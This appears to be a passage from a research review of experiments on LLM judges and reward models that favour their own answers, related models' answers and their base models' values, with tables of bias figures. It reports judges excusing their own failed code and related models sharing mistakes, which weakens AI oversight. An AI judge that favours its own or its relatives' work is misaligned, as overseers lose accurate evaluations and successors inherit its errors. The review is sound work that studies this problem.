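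The correction had a similar effect in mathematics, where only two of the 11 judges still favoured themselves significantly, both large Qwen models. Qwen2.5-72B still had a preference of 20 points, down from 54, although this is based on just 20 problems. On factual multiple-choice questions, seven of the 11 still favoured themselves.

The control would fail if the replacement answers were more obviously wrong than the judge's own. To check, Roytburg and colleagues repeated the analysis using only replacements that gave the same wrong answer as the judge. The results were similar, though less precise. This is the best evidence so far that the remaining preference isn't just a judge agreeing with its own conclusion.

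The control may also remove too much. If a judge favours familiar phrasing, and the replacement answer is as familiar to it as its own, the subtraction cancels a real bias. The 10.4% therefore measures the part that depends on the judge having written the answer. The other 90% isn't necessarily random error, and any part of it that consistently favours one kind of answer could still influence a model in training.

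### Does a checklist remove the bias?

All the experiments so far ask the judge to choose between two answers. Many developers use a rubric instead, which leaves less room for general impressions and might therefore reduce self-preference.

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested 12 models as both writers and judges. They began with criteria that a program can check, such as whether a text contains commas or whether code passes a particular test. They looked only at criteria that an answer failed, and divided the rate at which a judge wrongly passed its own answers by the rate at which it wrongly passed those of unrelated models. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

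On simple instructions such as avoiding commas, 11 of the 12 judges had ratios above 1, but most were so close to 1 that they could be due to chance. The ratios were much higher on programming problems. GPT-5 judged 97% of all the tests correctly, but when its own code failed a test, it wrongly passed the code 38% of the time. When unrelated models' code failed a test, it made this mistake 1.9% of the time, which gives a ratio of 20. The ratio was 6 for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b and 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

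Part of this could be because a strong programmer makes subtle mistakes that any judge would find hard to spot. To control for this, the researchers looked at tests that both GPT-5 and one other strong model had failed. GPT-5 was still 5 times as likely to pass its own code as Claude Sonnet 4.5's, and 12 times as likely to pass its own code as Qwen3-235B's. Both estimates are imprecise, but neither is compatible with a ratio of 1.

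It remains possible that GPT-5 misreads a problem in the same way when writing the code and when judging, and so passes any program based on that misreading. Pombal and colleagues have no equivalent of the check with identical wrong answers. In training, though, the result could be much the same, since the judge would reward the mistake whether it favoured its own answers or shared the misreading.

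The third set of criteria came from HealthBench, a collection of 5,000 medical conversations with criteria written by people, and was closer to what developers use for open-ended questions. A program can't check most of these criteria, so the majority verdict of five large models served as the reference. After adjusting for how strict each judge was in general, GPT-5 scored itself 4.6 points out of 100 higher than the reference did, and Gemma 3 4B scored itself 10.9 points higher. The two Llama 4 judges were less likely to excuse their own failures than other models' failures. GPT-5 was one of the 12 judges but not one of the five reference models, although gpt-oss-120b, from the same family, was. When the researchers removed each judge's family from the reference, GPT-5's ratio rose from 1.54 to 1.67.

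Judges favoured their own answers most on criteria about communication, and less on criteria about accuracy or following instructions. Communication is also the hardest of these to check with a program instead of a judge.

A checklist reduces the bias but evidently doesn't remove it. The open models that judged the simple instructions in several formats favoured their own answers considerably more when they chose between two answers than when they used a rubric. Asking about one criterion at a time gave slightly more bias than asking about all of them together.

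### A second test of the two explanations

Pombal and colleagues also tested recognition against familiarity, using the nine judges whose weights are public. They asked each judge whether it had written each answer. On programming problems, the ratio was 1.88 for judges' own answers that they recognized and 0.72 for those they didn't. The differences were in the same direction but smaller for medical conversations (1.01 and 0.78) and simple instructions (1.16 and 1.09).

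They then compared only answers with similar perplexity. If familiarity were the whole explanation, the ratio should have fallen to 1. Among the most familiar quarter of answers, it was still 1.48 for programming, but only 1.03 for medical conversations and 0.94 for simple instructions. The judges' own answers rarely fell into the other three quarters, so those comparisons provide very little evidence.

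These results favour recognition as the explanation for code and leave the question open elsewhere. They contradict Wataoka and colleagues less than it may seem, because a judge might decide whether it wrote a text by how familiar the text is. Length is a further complication, since the ratio for programming rose from 0.90 for a judge's shortest answers to 5.32 for its longest, and longer code may be harder to check. Separating these explanations would require an experiment that changes how recognizable an answer is without changing its perplexity, length or quality.

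### Attempts to reduce the bias

Most of these studies also tried to reduce self-preference. The results vary a lot from judge to judge, as the table shows.

| Remedy | Source | Larger effect | Smaller effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite both answers in the same style | Chen, Wang and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B: 18.7 to 7.2 points | Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct: 2.0 to 1.2 points |
| Compare answers on five qualities separately and take the majority | Yang and colleagues | LongCat-Flash-Chat: 70% less bias | Average of four models: 31.5% less |
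| Use the majority verdict of five judges | Pombal and colleagues | GPT-5's code: ratio of 20.2 to 4.2 | Simple instructions: no significant change |
| Have the judge reason before its verdict | Chen, Wei and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics: 57% to 19% | Llama-3.1-8B, factual questions: 48% to 41% |

In the first row, DeepSeek-V3 rewrote both answers to be, for example, humorous or attractive, while keeping their content. This removed more than half of Llama-3.1-8B's bias, which suggests that style accounts for much of it, though recognition and familiarity would explain the result equally well. Chen, Wang and colleagues also trained a Llama and a Qwen model on the same 200,000 conversations. The two models then overrated themselves by 2.1 and 1.1 points, compared with 6.1 and 7.6 for the versions that their developers had post-trained separately. Here the bias probably shrank because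 the models had come to write and judge more alike, so shared training is hardly a remedy for models inheriting one another's preferences.

The five-judge panel still included GPT-5, but it decided by majority, so GPT-5's vote could change the outcome only when the other four were split. Even so, the panel remained four times as likely to excuse GPT-5's failed code as failed code from unrelated models. The judges tended to make the same mistakes, which a majority vote can't correct.

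Having the judge reason before its verdict is the most disputed remedy. Chen, Wei and colleagues found that it helped in mathematics, and that models trained for long reasoning did better still. Roytburg and colleagues tested it against their control and got inconsistent results, with self-preference increasing in Qwen models. Yang and colleagues found that reasoning sometimes increased the bias between answers of equal quality, and Pombal and colleagues found no benefit from increasing GPT-5's reasoning effort.

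These findings are compatible if reasoning mainly helps the judge find the right answer. The judge would then pick fewer wrong answers, including its own, and so appear less biased on problems with a known solution. But reasoning would not necessarily make the judge treat its own mistakes more like other models' mistakes, and it would not help in the same way with two equally good answers, because there is no error to find. If this explanation is right, reasoning should help most on problems where a developer could have used an answer key instead.

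### From verdicts to training

None of these experiments trained a model on the judge's scores, so they cannot show what a successor would learn. They also compared the judge's answer with another model's, whereas GRPO compares several answers from the model being trained.

Whether judges favour their own answers because they recognize them or because the text is familiar matters more for training than for evaluation. Suppose a model judges its own answers during training, as in DeepSeek-V4, and adds a fixed bonus to each answer it recognizes as its own. If it recognizes every answer, the bonus cancels out. A bonus for familiar text would not cancel out, because some answers are more predictable than others, and training would make the predictable ones more common. Recognition could also matter if the judge is a predecessor, because it might mistake only a few of the new model's answers for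 its own and give those few an advantage.

These measurements also don't provide a value for *a*, which in the toy model is how much a judge's scores change when its own style changes. Most of them instead count how often a judge picks or excuses its own answers. Measuring *a* would require several versions of the same judge that differ only in how often they use a style, all scoring the same answers.

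## Experiments on whether judges favour related models

A judge's preference for its own answers matters less when the judge is used to train a different model, as in most pipelines. The preference is a greater risk if it extends to models that descend from the judge or belong to its family.

Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, tested this directly. In their experiments, one model (the generator) writes training data for another (the student), and then the generator or one of its relatives judges the student. If the student gains an unfair advantage from this relationship, they call it preference leakage, because the judge's preferences have leaked into the student through the training data. They distinguish three relations between generator and judge:

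- **Same model:** one model writes the data and judges the student.
- **Inheritance:** one of the two descends from the other, either because a developer fine-tuned it from the other's weights or because it learned from the other's outputs.
- **Same family:** both belong to a family such as GPT or Gemini, whose members usually share an architecture and much of their training data.

### Measuring preference leakage

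GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts. Li and colleagues then trained two smaller models, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 14B, on each set of answers separately, producing six students. They started from the pretrained versions because the instruction-tuned ones might already have learned from another model's outputs. The three models that had written the training answers then judged head-to-head comparisons between students with the same starting model, using 500 difficult questions from the Arena-Hard benchmark and 805 questions from the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark.

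The preference leakage score compares how two judges rate each other's students. Suppose generators A and B each have a student and give the following verdicts.

| Judge | A's student wins | B's student wins |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 40% |
| B | 50% | 50% |
| Average | 55% | 45% |

A's student averages 55% and does 5 points better than that under judge A, a relative gain of 9.1%. B's student averages 45% and does 5 points better than that under judge B, a relative gain of 11.1%. The score is the mean of these two gains, 10.1%. When the students are about equally good, the score is close to the number of points by which the judges disagree. The score is higher when the students are unequal. If the averages were 80% and 20%, the same 10-point disagreement would give a score of 15.6%.

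Both judges evaluate the same answers, so the score doesn't require a separate measure of quality. But it cannot show which judge is biased, and it would be zero if both had the same bias. The table gives the results, averaged over the two benchmarks.

| Generators, each also a judge | Mistral 7B students | Qwen2.5 14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
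| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |

Leakage on this scale can change which model wins. On AlpacaEval, GPT-4o's Mistral student won 55.1% of comparisons against Gemini's student when GPT-4o was the judge, but only 36.8% when Gemini was.

GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, however, agreed almost completely about each other's students. When Li and colleagues added Claude 3.5 Sonnet, its scores were 10% to 15% with GPT-4o and Gemini but close to zero with Llama. Llama may be a fairer judge. Three people compared the students' answers to 100 of the questions, and measured against their judgements, Gemini favoured its own students most and Llama favoured its own least. Llama's fairness doesn't fully explain its agreement with GPT-4o, since a bias in GPT-4o alone would have been enough to produce a positive score. Perhaps the GPT-4o and Llama students wrote so similarly that GPT-4o had little basis for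 favouring its own.

### How close the relation has to be

For reasons of cost, Li and colleagues tested the other relations only on the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini.

| Relation | Judges | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 23.6% |
| Inheritance, same prompts | GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 19.3% |
| Inheritance, different prompts | GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 22.3% |
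| Same family, same series | GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro | 2.8% |

The inheritance rows are the most relevant to lineages. The students of GPT-4o and Gemini wrote answers, and a second set of Mistral models was trained on those answers. The new models' training data included no text written by GPT-4o or Gemini, yet each judge favoured its own "grandchild" about as strongly as it had favoured its student. This is some evidence that a style can survive two rounds of imitation with little loss. It covers only preferences passed on through training on a model's outputs, because no judge influenced the training.

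Differences of a few points in this table probably mean nothing, since rewording the judges' instructions alone raised the Arena-Hard score for GPT-4o and Gemini from 28.7% to 38.7%. The drop from 23.6% to 2.8% is too large to dismiss as an effect of wording, but it may not be entirely due to the models being less closely related, because GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro are also much less capable judges. A judge that often guesses gives each student close to half the wins, which pushes the score towards zero whatever the judge's preferences are.

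### What carries the preference

Li and colleagues replaced between 30% and 90% of each student's training data with human writing or with text from a mixture of other models. The score rose steadily with the generator's share of the data, and they found no threshold below which the leakage disappeared.

The training method mattered more. The 23.6% came from students trained to imitate the generator's answers. In another version, Mistral was first trained on conversations written by people, then produced two answers to each prompt, and GPT-4o or Gemini chose the better one. The researchers then trained Mistral on these choices with direct preference optimization (DPO), a common method for learning from preference pairs, and the score was only 5.2%. This fits the idea that choosing among a model's own answers changes its style less than imitation does, but it is only one comparison, and the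 earlier training on human writing may have made the students more alike. When the students were given four of the generator's answers as examples in the prompt, with no training, the score was −2.7%.

The judges did not seem to recognize their students. When asked whether an answer came from a model trained on their own outputs, they were right between 41% and 53% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. When asked to pick their student's answer from two, GPT-4o was right 52% of the time, Gemini 44% and Llama 30%. Llama's accuracy was far enough below 50% to mean that it could tell the answers apart but attributed them to the wrong model. In 82% of cases, a small text classifier identified which of the three generators had taught a student, so the students' writing did have distinctive features.

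These results favour familiarity over recognition as the explanation, at least for relatives. A further test points to style. Li and colleagues had Qwen3-8B rewrite the answers to remove their style, formatting or wording while keeping the content. They used Gemini 2.0 because Gemini 1.5 was no longer available. For the GPT-4o and Gemini pair, the score fell from 17.5% to 9.0% without the original style, 9.8% without the formatting and 11.2% without the wording. Leakage was lowest on mathematical questions and higher on writing and programming, where there is more than one good way to answer.

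To compare remedies, the researchers used pairs of answers that people had already judged, with one answer in each pair from a student of GPT-4, such as the open model Vicuna. They took the rate at which the judge wrongly picked the student and subtracted the rate at which it wrongly picked the opponent.

| Remedy | Remaining bias (points) |
|---|---|
| None | 17.8 |
| Warn the judge against favouritism | 18.3 |
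| Have the judge reason first | 15.6 |
| Paraphrase the text before judging | 18.7 |
| Subtract one overall estimate of the bias | 20.7 |
| Subtract an estimate from similar comparisons | 7.3 |

Only the last method, contextual calibration, helped much. It requires a separate set of comparisons similar to the ones being judged, which a developer may not have for a new kind of task. It is surprising that paraphrasing failed, given the results of the rewriting experiment, but that experiment used different models and deliberately removed particular features.

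### Separating family bias from quality

Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, used human ratings to separate family bias from real differences in quality. Nine models from the GPT, Claude, Llama and Mistral families answered 596 prompts. Three trained raters scored each answer on qualities such as completeness and logical correctness, and the nine models scored the same answers. The researchers then fitted a regression, which in simplified form is:

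judge's score = judge's usual level + slope × human score + bonus for own answers + bonus for family's answers

The slope measures how closely a judge follows the human ratings, and the judge's usual level accounts for its general leniency. Suppose people rate answers from GPT-4o and Mistral Large equally, but GPT-3.5 Turbo consistently scores GPT-4o's answers 0.02 higher. The regression attributes that 0.02 to the family bonus.

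Spiliopoulou and colleagues found that GPT and Claude judges overrated models from their own families, but found no such bias in Llama or Mistral judges. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, overrated two earlier Claude models. The biases were small, but so were the differences between models, since average scores mostly fell between 0.90 and 1.0. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet differed by about 0.02, comparable to the bonus that judges gave their own answers.

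The human ratings were noisy. Agreement between raters averaged 0.28 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, partly because nearly all the scores were high. If the ratings miss real differences in quality, the regression can attribute those differences to family bias. However, the GPT and Claude biases remained when Spiliopoulou and colleagues replaced the human ratings with scores from models in a different family. Controlling for length didn't change the biases.

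Another solution is to hold the answers fixed and change the judge. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) used this method with four open model families and 9,312 judgments. Judges evaluated answers from related models but never their own. The table shows how often each family's answers won. A verdict that changed with the order of the answers counts as half a win.

| Family | Win rate with its own family's judge | Average win rate with the other three judges | Difference (points) |
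|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 |
| Qwen2.5 | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 |
| Gemma 2 | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 |

Once answer quality is accounted for, the Yi and Qwen judges are equally biased towards their own families' answers. The Yi judge gave Yi's answers slightly under half the wins, while the other judges gave them only 42%. The Qwen judge gave Qwen's answers a much higher share, but the other judges also thought those answers were the best. Two people also compared some of the answers, and adding their verdicts to the analysis did not weaken the effect.

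Other studies have found less favouritism. *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same kind of comparison and reports that a Gemma judge favoured its family by 3.8 points and a Llama judge by 2.6, while a Qwen judge marked its family down by 2.8. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), judges from OpenAI and Anthropic graded answers against a rubric, and each gave slightly higher scores to the other company's model. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) also reports no consistent family advantage with GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 as judges. However, Pombal and colleagues found that some judges using a rubric favoured related models' answers as well as their own.

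The newest models still favour their own answers in this kind of comparison. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answer 620 medical questions and rank all the answers. Every model ranked its own answers higher than the other seven did, by an average of 1.22 places out of eight. The other seven always included one of the model's relatives, so any bias towards relatives would make this figure an underestimate of self-preference.

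### A judge that favours its successors

Most of these studies group models by family without considering which came first. Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026), in *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, include a clear case of a predecessor judging its successors. They had 12 models that can process images write captions for 4,500 photographs, and each model then scored all the captions. To remove differences in the judges' leniency and the captions' quality, they adjusted the scores first by judge and then by caption writer. An adjusted score of 1 means a judge rated a model's captions one standard deviation higher than the 12 judges did on average.

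LLaVA-1.5, an open model from 2023, gave adjusted scores of 1.40 and 1.30 to its successors LLaVA-NeXT and LLaVA-OneVision. LLaVA-NeXT reuses the component that connects LLaVA-1.5's image and language parts, as well as some of its training data. LLaVA-OneVision learned partly from captions that a larger LLaVA-NeXT model had written. Because the successors inherited both weights and outputs, the experiment cannot show which caused the preference.

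LLaVA-1.5 was also an unusually erratic judge. It gave Qwen2.5-VL an adjusted score of −3.25, the lowest in the study, so two high scores from it are weaker evidence than they would be from a steadier judge. Koyama and colleagues found a broader pattern among four models built on Qwen, which gave one another above-average scores in 9 of 12 cases. But GPT-4o and DeepSeek-VL2, which come from different companies, also strongly favoured each other.

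### Family or similarity

That last pair raises the possibility that judges favour similar models, and that family matters only because relatives tend to be similar. Awuni and colleagues tested one kind of similarity by measuring how predictable each answer was to the judge. Answers from the judge's own family were more predictable, with a perplexity of about 2, compared with about 4 for other families. When they added this measure to their regression, the estimated effect of family fell by 61%. A broader measure of similarity in meaning and style had no predictive value.

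Familiarity may therefore account for much of family bias, but it doesn't necessarily cause 61% of the bias. For example, a judge might find an answer predictable because the answer is good. The remaining effect was still statistically significant, though the perplexity measure may have missed some of the familiarity because it used only the first 400 characters of each answer.

A different kind of similarity is making the same mistakes. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measure it on multiple-choice questions, correcting for the agreement that two models would reach by chance:

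similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two models each answer half the questions correctly, and each question has ten options. If their answers were independent, both would be right 25% of the time. Both would be wrong another 25% of the time, and would pick the same wrong option in a ninth of those cases, or 2.8% of all questions. Chance agreement is therefore 27.8%. If the models agree on 60% of the questions, their similarity is (0.60 − 0.278) ÷ (1 − 0.278), or about 0.45. The full version of the measure uses the probabilities the models give to every option instead of only their final choices.

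Goel and colleagues then had nine judges mark other models' written answers as right or wrong without an answer key. All nine gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlations between similarity and marks ranged from 0.35 to 0.65. Judges also favoured similar models from other families. In an example within one family, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct but only 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% to 41%).

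A judge may favour a related model's wrong answers, as it may its own, because both models make the same mistake rather than because it prefers a style. A successor trained by such a judge could inherit its errors instead of its preferences.

### Which models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined what predicts shared mistakes. On a leaderboard with 71 models and four-option questions, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice. Coming from the same company added only 2.2 percentage points. Accuracy mattered much more, and two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average chose the same wrong option about 13.5 points more often than two average models.

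Among 349 open models on another leaderboard, the order was reversed. Sharing a company added 6.6 points and sharing an architecture added 7.6, while the same difference in accuracy added about 5. Models can also have close ties without sharing an official family name. A Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two models.

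Evidence on whether related judges make the same mistakes is also mixed. Researchers measure shared errors as a correlation, where 0 means that two judges err independently and 1 means that they always err together. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used 21 judges to check labels for online products, reports a correlation of 0.53 within families and 0.34 between them. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) predicted in advance that judges from the same family would share more errors. The prediction held on one dataset but not on another, even though the same-family judges in their main panel were the same model with two different prompts.

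The most capable judges tended to make similar errors, regardless of which company built them. On one benchmark, Hossain and colleagues found that errors had an average correlation of 0.42 between leading judges from different companies and 0.40 among three Gemini models. The average between leading models and small open ones was only 0.07.

Mistakes in the benchmark could explain part of this. If a reference label is wrong, every judge that picks the better answer is marked wrong, so the judges appear to share an error. Bad labels account for a larger share of apparent errors when the judges are more accurate. Hossain and colleagues found that random label errors barely changed their estimate for the open models, but those models make many more errors of their own than the leading models do, so the check is only weak evidence about the leading models.

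To the extent that the shared errors are real, adding judges provides less independent evidence than their number suggests. If *n* judges have an average error correlation of ρ, they are equivalent to about *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine judges with a correlation of 0.391 were equivalent to only 2.2 independent judges. A developer who replaces a predecessor with another company's judge may therefore avoid the predecessor's preference for familiar writing but still reward many of the same mistakes.

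## What reward models take from the models they are built on

Like most reward models, judge J in the imaginary pipeline began as a copy of an existing language model, model A. If J keeps some of A's preferences, they could reach a successor even if people supplied every label and the successor never saw any text A wrote.

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*. They compared reward models built on Meta's Llama with others built on Google's Gemma and found that the two groups differed in which values they rewarded. They traced the difference to Llama and Gemma themselves.

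### Scoring every possible one-word answer

Their method, exhaustive token search, comes from an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025). A language model has a fixed vocabulary, about 128,000 tokens for Llama 3 and 256,000 for Gemma 2, which is small enough that every token can be tested. The researchers took the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", had a reward model score each token as the answer, and sorted the tokens by score. One small reward model built on Gemma gave "LOVE" 4.56, "miracle" 3.86 and "Hitler" −9.50.

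The search is certain to find the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring one-token answers, which a sample might miss. It is limited to one token because each additional token multiplies the number of possible answers by the size of the vocabulary.

For this question, a Gemma-based reward model gave its top scores to variations of "Love" and a Llama-based one to variations of "Freedom", although the same developer had trained both on the same preference data. To test whether this difference was part of a broader pattern, Christian, Thompson and colleagues borrowed word lists that psychologists use to measure values in text. One list covers agency, the pursuit of individual goals (freedom, success, ability), and another covers communion, relationships with other people (love, family, friendship).

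They tested ten reward models from a public leaderboard, six built on versions of Llama 3 and four on Gemma 2. They wrote 54 versions of the question, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst, with changes of wording such as "greatest" for "best" or "of all time" for "ever". For each model and question, they took the median rank of the agency words and of the communion words.

When the question asked for the best thing, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. When it asked for the worst thing, both differences reversed. A model that merely gave high scores to a certain kind of word would instead rank it highly in both cases. The differences were moderate, with group averages about four-tenths of a standard deviation apart (Cohen's *d* of 0.40 to 0.43) and a lot of overlap between the groups.

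The difference between Gemma-based and Llama-based models is also relative, since both had more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-scoring tokens. Gemma-based models averaged 5 communion words and no agency words, while Llama-based models averaged 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words.

A second set of word lists, covering five moral themes, gave less consistent results. When the question asked for the best thing, Llama-based models ranked words about authority and fairness higher than Gemma-based models did, while Gemma-based models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. When the question asked for the worst thing, only the difference for care clearly reversed. For authority, loyalty and sanctity, the same group ranked the words higher for both questions, which looks more like a response to the words themselves than a moral preference.

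The ten models also differ in size. Three of the four Gemma-based models have 27 billion weights, while none of the Llama-based ones has more than 8 billion. From this comparison alone, size could explain part of the difference in results.

### The same difference in the base models

If the reward models got these preferences from Llama and Gemma, the preferences should be visible before any reward training. Christian, Thompson and colleagues measured how likely Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B were to answer the same questions with each word. Llama ranked agency words higher and Gemma ranked communion words higher, with the same reversal for "worst". This was true of both the instruction-tuned versions and the pretrained versions, which had not yet learned to answer questions.

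Results from pretrained models need careful interpretation. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) gave three pretrained models multiple-choice questions about values. The models picked the first option at least 94.9% of the time, so the researchers did not treat the choices as values. Christian, Thompson and colleagues avoided this problem by not offering a list of options.

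The toy model of a lineage assumed that a judge favours whatever it writes more often, and that this bias is proportional to how often the judge writes it. Here, reward models broadly gave higher scores to the words that their base model was more likely to write, which supports the first assumption but not the second.

### Reading two models as a reward

Christian, Thompson and colleagues also compared the base models in a way that did not depend on word lists. The exponential formula from the theory section gives a trained model's probabilities when the starting model and the rewards are known. Solving it for the reward gives

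reward of an answer = (1 ÷ β) × log(new probability ÷ old probability) + a constant

The constant is the same for every answer to a given question, so it doesn't affect how the answers rank. The formula doesn't require the "new" model to have come from the "old" one, so we can put Gemma in place of the old model and Llama in place of the new one. The result is the reward that would have turned Gemma into Llama, which the researchers call an implicit reward.

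Suppose Gemma answers "Freedom" 4% of the time and Llama 40% of the time. The ratio is 10, and its natural logarithm is 2.30. But a meaningless token with a probability of one in a trillion under Gemma and one in a billion under Llama would get 6.91, although either model would almost never write it. The researchers therefore multiply the logarithm by the average of the two probabilities. "Freedom" then scores 0.22 × 2.30, or 0.51, and the meaningless token scores almost zero.

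Those percentages are invented, but they produce a score close to the real one. When Llama 3.2 3B was compared with Gemma 2 2B on the "greatest thing ever" question, "Freedom" scored 0.504, the highest of 85,517 tokens. "Love" scored −0.386, the second lowest. The lowest was the pair of asterisks that marks bold text, so a formatting habit separated the two models at least as much as any value did. The words also don't divide neatly by meaning, since "Friend" came sixth among the tokens that Llama favoured.

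To test the measure, the researchers trained a copy of Gemma to answer such questions with one of ten words about authority, including "obedience" and "hierarchy". When they compared the copy with the original, all ten words were at the top of the list.

They then paired every instruction-tuned Llama 3 model from 1 to 70 billion weights with every Gemma 2 model, 21 pairs in all. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in every pair, and with one exception the gap grew as either model got larger. The score depends on probabilities, so the gap may grow because larger models give the same favourite answer more consistently, rather than because they hold the preference more strongly.

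### How preference data wears down an inherited bias

None of this shows what happens during reward training, when thousands of preference pairs push both reward models towards the same judgments. Christian, Thompson and colleagues therefore trained two reward models, starting from instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, on the same 77,000 preference pairs with the same settings. This removed the differences between the reward models' developers, datasets and training methods, and nearly all of the difference in size. They saved a copy of each model every 1,000 steps and ran the token search on each copy.

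The gap between the two models was widest at the start and narrowed over the first four copies. The Gemma-based model raised its ranking of agency words such as "choice" and lowered communion words such as "neighbors", while the Llama-based model raised "families" and lowered "decision". The rankings then stabilized, and a gap remained until the end. Each step used 16 pairs, so the narrowing had stopped after about 64,000 pairs, before the models had gone through the whole dataset once.

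One likely reason reward models keep some of their base models' preferences is that ordinary preference data contain little information about questions such as whether freedom is better than love. Bradley-Terry training changes the scores only where this helps predict which answer won. If accuracy, clarity or safety decides most of the comparisons, a reward model can predict the winners well and still keep much of its base model's preferences on other subjects.

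The researchers also varied the amount of data, using a second dataset, and extended the comparison to Qwen2.5 3B and to reward models from other developers.

| Base models compared | Preference pairs | Agency and communion gap after training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama and Gemma | 13,000 to 53,000 | Remains |
| Llama and Gemma | 77,000 (first dataset) | Narrower, but remains |
| Llama and Gemma | 106,000 | Mitigated |
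| Qwen and either of the others | About 100,000 | Remains |
| Llama and Gemma, other developers' models | Over 630,000 | Large |

Christian, Thompson and colleagues conclude that it took roughly 100,000 pairs or more to mitigate the difference between Llama and Gemma. That figure does not apply to every model. The Qwen-based model favoured communion even more than the Gemma-based one, and its preference did not weaken, and may have grown, during training on the first dataset.

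The reward models in the last row of the table were trained differently. They keep the part of the base model that predicts text, and their training includes a term that preserves their ability to write. This may also preserve the base model's preferences, though the researchers did not test that explanation separately. If it is right, the training method can matter more than a sixfold increase in data.

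The evidence on quantity is limited in other ways. Each setting appears to have been run only once, and the training curves come from one question. The researchers also used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small set of additional ones. Training all the weights might or might not remove more of the inherited bias, so developers who train that way can't assume that these numbers apply to them.

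### How far the result reaches

The reward models in these experiments were built on Gemma 2 and Llama 3, which date from 2024, and they score an answer directly. Judges that write out their reasoning before scoring, like NVIDIA's, could behave differently. The base model's preferences might affect the reasoning as well as the score, or the reasoning might bring in considerations that outweigh those preferences.

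One-word answers are a more serious limitation, because almost nobody trains a model on them. Christian, Kirk and colleagues found similar patterns when they used an optimization method to search for high-scoring answers of several tokens, but these were still short phrases. The 54 questions also differ only in wording, and the format might matter. In *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, Hung (2026) asked chat models about 15 outcomes, such as being shut down, in five different formats. Among the five models that gave enough usable answers, 87.6% of the variation that distinguished one model's preferences from another's depended on the format. Hung did not test reward models, but his result is a reason to check the agency and communion difference with another kind of question.

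*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models, including newer ones built on Llama 3.1 and Qwen3, on full-length answers. To estimate how strongly an answer reflected a particular language model's style, the paper measured how much more predictable the answer was to that model than to nine others. It then correlated this measure with the reward. The correlations averaged only about 0.1 in size, but every reward model had correlations of 0.2 to 0.4, positive or negative, with the styles of particular language models. Squared, a correlation in that range accounts for 4% to 16% of the variation in how the reward model ranked the answers.

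This shows that reward models respond to the styles of particular models, but not that they inherit this response from their base model. Fein and colleagues suggest that reward models may instead learn it from preference datasets, which contain many answers from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, by recognizing whichever styles tended to win. If so, a developer could remove the base model's influence completely and still have a reward model that favours certain families. Fein and colleagues do cite a finding from the benchmark paper *RewardBench 2* (2025) that reward models rank answers from their own base model's lineage slightly higher on average.

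Reward models take on abilities as well as preferences from their base models. *RewardBench 2* compared reward models trained on identical data from different bases. The one built on Qwen2.5 7B scored 71.6% on mathematics, compared with 61.7% for the one built on Llama 3.1 8B and 69.9% for the one built on the much larger Llama 3.1 70B. Qwen models are strong at mathematics. A developer who chooses a base model for its accuracy may therefore also be choosing its values without having examined them.

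### From reward models to trained models

Christian, Thompson and colleagues write that these biases will show up in models trained on the rewards, but this is an inference, since they did not train any. A preference for "Freedom" as a one-word answer might have no effect on a model that mostly receives questions about code, or it might influence thousands of answers to people asking for advice about careers and families.

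*RewardBench 2* included training runs, but it measured skill rather than values. It used 17 reward models to train the same starting model, Tulu 3 8B, by reinforcement learning. Reward models built from a different starting model often failed to improve Tulu 3 8B, even when they had high benchmark scores. This gives developers a practical reason to build the reward model from the same lineage as the model they are training, but doing so is also most likely to reward the preferences that lineage already has.

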